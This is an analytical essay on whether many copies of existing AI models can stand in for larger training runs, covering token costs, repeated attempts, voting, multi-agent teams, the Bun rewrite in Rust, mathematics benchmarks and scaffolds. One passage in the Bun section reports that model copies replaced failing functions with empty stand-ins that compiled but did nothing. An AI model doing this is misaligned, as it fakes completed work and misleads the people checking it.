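Using more tokens would cancel some of these gains. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, splitting a task among several coordinated agents multiplied its cost by between 1.7 and 4, depending on the group of models. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), runs that used more tokens on programming tasks were no more likely to succeed, and token use varied greatly between problems and even between runs.

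The strongest models also appear to need more computation per token than GPT-5 did. Epoch priced GPT-5's output at $10 per million tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's costs $40. If prices even roughly track computation, a given set of chips produces far fewer tokens with Astra, though Astra may need fewer tokens to finish a job. Long tasks also slow token production, because the chips have to keep fetching from memory a growing record of what the model has read and written, which lowers their utilisation.

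The total of 120 million workers is possible only if the chips are busy day and night. If all the work had to be done during the same eight hours, they could support only 40 million. Time zones would spread the load, and jobs such as overnight bookkeeping can wait, but a customer-service agent has to answer when the customer calls. Today's chips are also already in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reported that developers were already running into rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use. Anyone running many new copies would have to outbid these existing users or wait for new chips.

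The largest uncertainty is how many more tokens harder work needs. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, an essay based on a simple model of the labour market, assumes 100,000 tokens per human hour for routine office work, 100 million for expert work and 10 billion for work at the frontier of a field. Its author admits these are mostly guesses. At those rates, the 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI produced each day in 2025 would match 24 million routine workers, but only about 24,000 experts or 240 people at the frontier. The essay nevertheless concludes that most people with office jobs do work that needs relatively little computation, so the limits of AI models' abilities protect those jobs much more than any shortage of chips does.

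## What many copies of one model can and cannot do

An estimate of 100 million AI workers assumes that a thousand copies get a thousand times as much done as one. This is true when the copies work on separate jobs, such as sorting the invoices of a thousand firms, because no copy needs to know what the others are doing. But much valuable work, such as finding one obscure bug or designing one aircraft, is a single job. Many copies can each attempt the whole job, which helps if somebody can recognise a success, or they can divide it up, which helps if the parts don't depend on each other too much.

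### Repeated attempts at one job

Copies with identical weights don't always give identical answers, because the software picks each token partly at random from the likeliest candidates. A second attempt may therefore succeed where the first failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

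If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2%, then 200 attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one success. But on average only four of the 200 answers are right, so an answer picked at random still has a 2% chance of being right. Repeated attempts therefore help only if p is above zero and there is a way to check the answers, such as a test that runs the program or software that verifies a proof.

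Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect of repeated attempts using models that are long out of date. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap coding model, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56%, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. The benchmark included tests that identified the successful repairs, but an engineer facing a new fault might have to write such tests first.

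The successes were also spread unevenly. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance per attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, not 56%. Even at 1% per attempt, a fault would have had a 92% chance of being fixed, so for many of the remaining 44%, the model's chance must have been close to zero. Additional attempts also helped less and less. On many of the tasks Brown and colleagues tried, each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of solved problems.

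The results were much worse without a reliable checker. On a set of mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote, or with a second model trained to score answers. With the method that gained the most from the extra 9,900 attempts, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

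They also found a case where p was effectively zero. Pythia, an older family of research models, solved none of a set of programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Newer models solve many contest problems, so one model's failure doesn't show that later models will fail too.

### Voting and shared mistakes

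When there is no checker, copies can vote. Suppose three copies are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if the copies always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time, so paying for the two extra copies doesn't improve accuracy.

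In most real cases, copies share some mistakes but not others. Suppose every copy gives the same wrong answer to 5% of the questions, other mistakes are independent, and each copy is right 90% of the time overall. A majority vote among three copies would raise accuracy to about 94%, but no number of votes could raise it above 95%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the software company Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company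 agreed more often, but so did accurate models with no obvious connection. The questions may explain some of the agreement, since a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key would lead good models to the same answer.

These were different models, and copies of one model probably share even more of their mistakes. On Helm, a text model and a version of it that could also handle images agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

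Shared mistakes also make copies less reliable at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer. It therefore overrated models that were less accurate than itself.

Shared errors can matter even when copies do separate jobs. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably weak by any standard. Still, if one firm's model underrates a person, the next firm's model may too, and if all the firms used copies of one model, applying elsewhere would hardly help.

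### A million small steps

Voting can work very well when the steps are small and the model knows how to do them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, strong models that were asked for the whole solution at once succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

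Meyerson and colleagues instead used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and asked each copy for a single move. Each copy received a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position. At least three copies attempted each move, and the software requested more answers until one answer was three votes ahead of every alternative. The software also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed all the moves without an error.

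Why were so few votes enough? Suppose that a copy gets a move right with probability p and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the probability of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a system without voting has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a job twice as long costs little more than twice as much to run.

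The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and in the experiment they nearly were. When the model attempted each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, shared mistakes were more common than expected by chance, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed some of these shared mistakes.

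This is consistent with the evidence on correlated errors, because models make two kinds of mistake. A model that knows how to do a step will occasionally slip, but different copies slip in different places, so voting corrects these errors. If the model misunderstands the step, most copies will probably make the same mistake, and the vote will go to the wrong answer.

The puzzle also leaves out much of what makes long jobs hard. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps, and they acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. Their experiment tests only whether copies can carry out a plan, whereas a lawyer preparing a case has to make the plan and work out the steps along the way. Meyerson and colleagues have also tried letting copies divide up a problem themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but they leave open which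 important problems can be broken into small enough pieces.

### Work that has to be done in order

Copies of the model can vote on a move in the puzzle at the same time, but the next move has to wait for the result. At two seconds per move, the solution would take 24 days, no matter how many chips were available.

Most jobs mix sequential work with work that can run in parallel. Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 10 of those hours consist of steps that have to follow one another. If 90 copies share the other 90 hours of work equally, the job takes 11 hours. With a million copies, it still takes at least 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work is sequential, n copies speed up the job by a factor of

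1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

which can never exceed 1/f.

The formula leaves out the work of coordination. Each copy works only from its own text, so copies have to use tokens writing and reading messages to share their findings. This can make a team perform worse than a single agent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), led by a different Kim, examines when this happens. It compares single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to 2025. Depending on the kind of team, agents worked separately, debated with one another, reported to a coordinator, or had both a coordinator and direct contact with their peers. Teams and single agents had the same total budget. The table gives the average share of tasks completed by a single agent and by the best and worst kinds of team.

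| Benchmark | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in the game Minecraft) | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

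Small differences on the last two benchmarks mean little, because each model attempted only 20 problems with each arrangement. Across all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

Finance Agent suited teams because its questions divide naturally. One agent could read the news about regulation, another could search company filings, a third could assess the effect on operations, and a coordinator could combine the findings. In PlanCraft, each action depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another do the crafting, and a third check the inventory, which all of them could already see. The agents' messages to each other used up tokens they needed for the task.

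Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to worsen performance when a single agent already completes more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is less certain than the contrast between finance and crafting, because the effect behind it was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance once their statistical model allowed for having only six benchmarks. When agents worked separately, the rate of failed tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2-fold error amplification reported for these agents measures the extra computation caused by failures of coordination.

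The fixed budget limits what we can learn from the experiment about abundant copies. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, less than a twentieth of what GPT-5 typically used on METR's hour-long software tasks. Someone with spare chips could give every agent a full budget, and teams might then do better. But bigger teams would still have more to read and write. Kim and colleagues estimate that rounds of work rise from about 7 for a single agent to 157 for a team of ten.

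*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern among agents that build web applications together. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose when more joined. Token use measures efficiency, so this result doesn't show whether larger teams built better applications.

### The port of Bun

Some jobs can use more than eight copies at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one that kept up to 64 copies of Claude busy at the same time. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been causing crashes. One engineer completed the port in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows.

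Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so his account is the developer's own. Willison provides some outside confirmation that the result is in use. He searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the decisions into a guide. Other copies then worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, and recorded that for the translators. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the workflow on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others checked it for mistakes, and another corrected them. Within minutes, the copies were undoing one another's unsaved work because they shared a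 folder. Sumner banned the commands responsible and later divided the copies among four folders.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Sumner counted roughly 16,000 of those errors. The copies then had to make Bun start, run its tests and fix the failures. These stages had to happen in order, because nobody could run the tests until the program compiled. Adding any number of copies to the translation stage would therefore have saved at most two of the 11 days. Within each stage, though, copies could work on different errors or failing tests at the same time.

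The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which is 690 days of human work if each worked 230 days. The copies produced 690 million tokens of output, or a million per day of human work. That is near the bottom of the 0.8 million to 8 million range that METR's tests implied for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because it rests on Sumner's guess about the engineers.

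The job was easy to divide because the design already existed. Sumner kept the old structure, so a copy could translate one file without making design decisions that the rest of the program would have to fit. The written guides settled many of the remaining decisions in advance. Engineers building a new product make these decisions as they go, and each one can force changes in someone else's work.

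It was also unusually easy to check. The reviewing copies could compare the new code with the old, and the compiler rejected whole classes of mistakes. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked on both versions. On one system, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks, and Sumner says his team skipped or deleted none. The checking process still needed supervision. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, copies replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing, and he had to tell the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

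Even after all this, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Three copies of one model could easily misread such code in the same way, and the tests did not cover those cases.

Moving a bank's old payroll program to a modern language would have many of the same advantages if the bank had good tests. Designing a new payroll service would not, because there would be no old program to compare it with, so people would have to judge whether it did what they wanted.

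## Whether stronger systems are needed, and whether only larger training runs provide them

No number of copies can do a job that the model has no chance of doing. The argument that more copies are not enough relies on this limit, but it also depends on two other claims: that a transformation requires qualitatively stronger systems, and that only larger training runs can produce them. "Qualitatively stronger" could mean that a system sometimes succeeds at tasks where earlier systems never did, or that it replaces a whole worker instead of doing some of the worker's tasks.

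### From never to sometimes

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) solved none.

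Solving two problems out of 68, against none, is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, both solutions would come from the same model about half the time. The repeat attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved those two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, for at most $271 each time, while each of the other four models failed at both. If the other models had a one-in-three chance on each attempt, all eight attempts would have failed only about 4% of the time. Their chances were probably much lower than Astra's, though not necessarily zero.

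The budgets were not quite equal. OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so the software calculated its spending using Sol's prices. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405.

They then spent more on Astra alone. All the attempts cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the original run, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the other problems, all failed. That is only about three attempts per problem, too few to show that any particular problem was impossible. But so many failures suggest that the average chance of success per attempt was below about 2%. The older models got no extra attempts, so we don't know what they could have done with more money.

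Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. That release had no fixed budget, so we can't tell from it whether the solutions came from a stronger model or heavier spending.

A score of zero can also be misleading, because some models may have found an argument but failed to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, from outside the benchmark, of how much longer an argument can be in Lean. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The argument took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

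That disproof complicates the idea of a move from zero to above zero. It looked like a new ability, but The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the public could already use, to reproduce it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that Sol and Fable later proved one of Astra's ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. People who repeat a discovery have an advantage, since they know which question is worth the effort. Even so, some older models appeared unable to solve certain problems only because nobody had asked them to try.

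### From tasks to whole jobs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on long, connected work with a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in three of its ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so these results measure the ability to complete a long task and don't predict success against a well-protected company.

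The difference in average steps is modest, but an employer who needs the whole job done would care mainly about how often each model finishes. A small improvement per step can greatly increase that rate. Suppose a job has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 96% of the time finishes about 27%. The second model could look like a replacement for a worker while the first looked like an unreliable assistant, although they differ only in how reliably they do each step. If the weaker model could notice its mistakes and try again, extra tokens might close much of the gap. In AISI's test, scores were still rising when the models reached the token limit.

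Replacing a worker may take more than a higher success rate, as mathematics shows. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests whether models can solve problems, not find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. Even if a model solved all 68 problems in the benchmark, mathematicians would still have to choose the next questions and work out what the answers meant.

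These comparisons are evidence that newer models can do things older ones can't do at the same price. They are much weaker evidence that a transformation needs such models, because few jobs involve settling famous conjectures. A model can also lead in one field and trail in another. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, which is much closer to ordinary paid work.

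### Trading training for inference

An older model can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more computation on each task, for example by reasoning for longer or trying repeatedly. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much extra computation per task would make up for a given reduction in training computation, for models of GPT-4's time.

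| Type of task | Increase in inference | Reduction in training computation it makes up for |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

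They had seen the largest trade only in programming problems and formal proofs, and they expected few economically important tasks to allow it.

Newer data give a similar rate for ordinary questions. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups models by training computation and looks at the best scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The paper describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of 14. The factor is probably smaller when measured in computation, because models with more training are usually larger and use more computation per token. If the models with more training were three times as large, the models with less training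 would need only about five times as much computation to reach the same score.

The groups contain different models from different dates, so they differ in more than training computation. Two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one used nine times as much training computation and scored higher at every token budget. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. But on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more per token. Extra inference may therefore be a better substitute for training in routine work than in difficult technical work.

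Using more computation to run a model can substitute for a larger training run only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, although the newest models kept improving up to a higher number. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the trade works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

In an October 2026 test, First Proof (2026), a project that sets AI systems research problems in mathematics, found that Astra alone solved seven of ten for $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors. The systems had different scaffolds, so the model was not the only difference, but spending over 50 times as much as Astra alone did not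 come close to making up for the weaker model.

Even where using more tokens per job can substitute for more training, the same chips can then run fewer copies. The chips of late 2025 could have matched very roughly 100 million workers on tasks that models could already do. If each job needed 14 times as many tokens to reach the quality of a model with ten times the training, those chips would match only about 7 million workers.

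Developers could get more from repeated attempts by planning for them before training. They usually divide a training budget between model size and amount of data according to a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when a model will make repeated attempts at each task, developers should train a much smaller model on much more data. This doesn't require a larger training run, but it does require training a new model, so it isn't an option if developers can use only existing weights.

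### How much recent progress came from larger runs

There is substantial evidence that scale was decisive for models released before the spring of 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of training computation from the effects of release date and developer. Among the best models, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance.

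The choice of models probably exaggerates this share. The frontier comparison runs from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a period in which the training computation of the top models grew almost 5,000-fold. Starting instead from GPT-4, which was already available in March 2023, would make that growth much smaller. GPT-4.5 was also inefficient for its size. Mertens and colleagues find that it compares worse with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 does with Meta's.

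Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4. Over the same period, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total, but some of them didn't produce the best models.

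Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training. They then found better ways to train models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could reduce the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training.

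This is good evidence against the claim that only larger runs produce stronger systems. But the computation used for reinforcement learning was growing quickly, and it could do so without adding much to the total only because it began as a small part of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this computation tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and another tenfold increase would then make the whole run more than five times as large. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected this pace to last not much more than a year, and GPT-6 to need more training computation than GPT-5. If total training computation stayed fixed, reinforcement learning could eventually grow only by taking computation away from pretraining.

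Better methods might get more out of the same amount of computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, but notes that the data are limited.

A model can have a smaller final training run than its predecessor and still take more computation to develop. Epoch AI thinks this is probably true of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A halt that also restricted experiments would be much harder to work around than a cap on the largest training run.

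AISI reports a more recent example of progress without a new model. It received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step exercise in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version also finished a second exercise, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI doesn't explain what Anthropic changed.

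### What better algorithms can add at a fixed scale

If training runs stopped growing, progress in training would depend on better algorithms and data. Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which the computation needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. At that rate, gains equivalent to a tenfold larger run would take between 1.3 and 3.3 years. With training computation also growing fivefold a year, the same gains would take between eight months and a year. Halting that growth would therefore slow progress to between a third and a half of its previous speed.

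Other estimates range much more widely. The table combines figures from Mertens and colleagues with figures from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The yearly rates are approximate conversions of their totals.

| What is compared | Source | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress shared by all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 | Mertens and colleagues | 7.5 times | 3 to 4 times |
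| Smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, 2023 to early 2025 | Mertens and colleagues | 50 times | 6 times |
| Smallest model from any developer to reach 15% | Mertens and colleagues | nearly 8,000 times | 60 times |
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | An earlier estimate that Gundlach and colleagues re-examine | 22,000 times | 2.5 times |
| Pretraining at small scale, same period | Gundlach and colleagues | under 100 times | at most 1.5 times |

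The rate of 60 describes how efficiently somebody could reproduce a low score, so it is a poor guide to progress at the frontier. Small models can also learn from text that larger models generate, and Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's training should then count towards the smaller model's total. If it should, part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally accurately. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. They also compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Its advantage grew with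 scale. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for at 2023 training scale came from the switch to transformers and the move to Chinchilla scaling, a rule for balancing model size and training data.

This supports the claim that stronger systems need larger runs, since much of what looks like algorithmic progress may have appeared only because runs were growing. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and the results for large models are extrapolations. Also, if training runs stopped growing today, they would still be very large, so developers would keep the gains that scale has already made available.

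*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show how progress could stall. In the model, better algorithms raise capability only until they make full use of the available training computation. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the findings. Developers may have invented algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected larger runs. If the size of runs were limited for a long time, they might look for ways to get more out of the runs they had, as some university laboratories already do.

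The most relevant measure would be how much capability rises each year when training computation stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attempts to measure this by comparing models trained with similar amounts of computation. Its estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. All are above zero, but the highest is 16 times the lowest.

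Companies with little computing power provide a partial test of whether larger training runs are needed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation. But a company that follows others can copy methods the leaders have already proved, and if every company's runs stopped growing, there would be no leader to copy. The followers may also be further behind on hard problems than general benchmarks suggest. First Proof contrasts the Kimi system's failure with the roughly four-month lag Epoch AI measured in May 2026 between the best downloadable models and the best closed ones.

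Nobody outside the companies can separate the effect of scale from that of better methods in the models of 2026, because developers don't publish how much computation they used for training. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilisation. Half as many chips running for half as long would give a quarter of that total. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers the training computation of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, so using those figures to explain the scores would be circular. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 could therefore have come from a much larger run, better training methods, or both.

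## How far an existing model can be improved or taught on the job

If nobody could train a larger model, developers and their customers could still make existing models more useful. They could change the software or text around a model without changing its weights, or train it a little further for a particular job.

| Method | What it involves | Strictest version of the question that allows it |
|---|---|---|
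| Better scaffold | Rewriting the software that plans the work and manages the model's text | Fixed weights |
| Tools | Connecting the model to databases, search engines or a computer that can run code | Fixed weights |
| Stored memory | Saving notes or records of past jobs for later copies to look up | Fixed weights |
| Long prompts | Sending manuals, examples and past work along with each request | Fixed weights |
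| Fine-tuning | Adjusting the weights, or training a small add-on to them, on examples from the job | Fixed base model |
| Reinforcement learning on job data | Letting the model attempt the job and reinforcing the attempts that score well | Fixed base model |
| Models designed to learn while running | Training a new model that keeps updating some of its weights as it reads | Fixed training scale |

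The methods also differ in what they require. According to the survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), training a small add-on often works about as well as adjusting all the weights, but it requires access to the weights and some computation. Anyone can write a longer prompt, but the model has to process it with every request. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8 per million input tokens, a firm that attached a 50,000-token manual to each of 10,000 daily requests would pay $4,000 a day for the manual, before any discount for reused text.

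In 2023, Davidson and several co-authors surveyed methods like these, which they called "post-training enhancements". Developers now routinely train models to reason step by step and to use a web browser, so adding those abilities to today's models wouldn't produce the same gains again.

### What a better scaffold adds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting, and the score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how Astra did with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's context management, which carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long.

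At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so the Provider Adapter raised the score by about 36 percentage points. It also reduced the cost from $26,098 to $17,332. The 62.7% was Astra's best score with the Standard harness, while its best with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%, at a different reasoning setting. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, so keeping its earlier work helped more than reasoning harder.

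Much of this gain probably came from removing a handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. But ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already keep the reasoning and summarise long records, so the higher score doesn't mean that Sol will do better work for their users than it did before.

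The result is also a poor guide to most paid work. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. Fixed rules also make it easier for software to help, because a program can simulate a game exactly but can't do the same for a client negotiation. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model wrote programs that simulated individual games and searched for solutions. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with a scaffold that included such tools, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, Opus 5 needed better software to master these games, not more training.

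Scaffolds also affect performance on tasks that resemble jobs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 series of five linked assignments, written by people who do such work. In one series, an engineer who maintains a chip design has to list the changes in a newer version, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the repairs to the old design, prepare it for a security review and write a notice for customers. The paper tested six models with each of two scaffolds and allowed one resubmission after feedback. The models completed an average of 28% of the assignments with Hermes-Agent and 17% with OpenClaw. A firm with a poor scaffold could therefore gain a lot by switching to a better one, but most of the work would still be unfinished.

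### Patel's argument

A new employee who completed only 28% of her assignments might complete most of them a year later. Patel argues that models don't improve in this way and that this explains much of their limited use. His argument has four premises:

1. Workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, learn from their failures and improve with practice.
2. Models don't keep what they learn on the job.
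3. Written instructions are a poor substitute for learning by practice.
4. Training a model separately for each part of a job is a poor substitute too.

He concludes that large firms haven't rebuilt their work around AI because it lacks an ability they need, not because their managers are too conservative.

To support the second premise, he describes writing an essay with a model one passage at a time. The first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites them. After about four paragraphs the model has picked up his taste and its suggestions improve, but the next session starts from nothing. Session summaries don't fully solve this problem. He says Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

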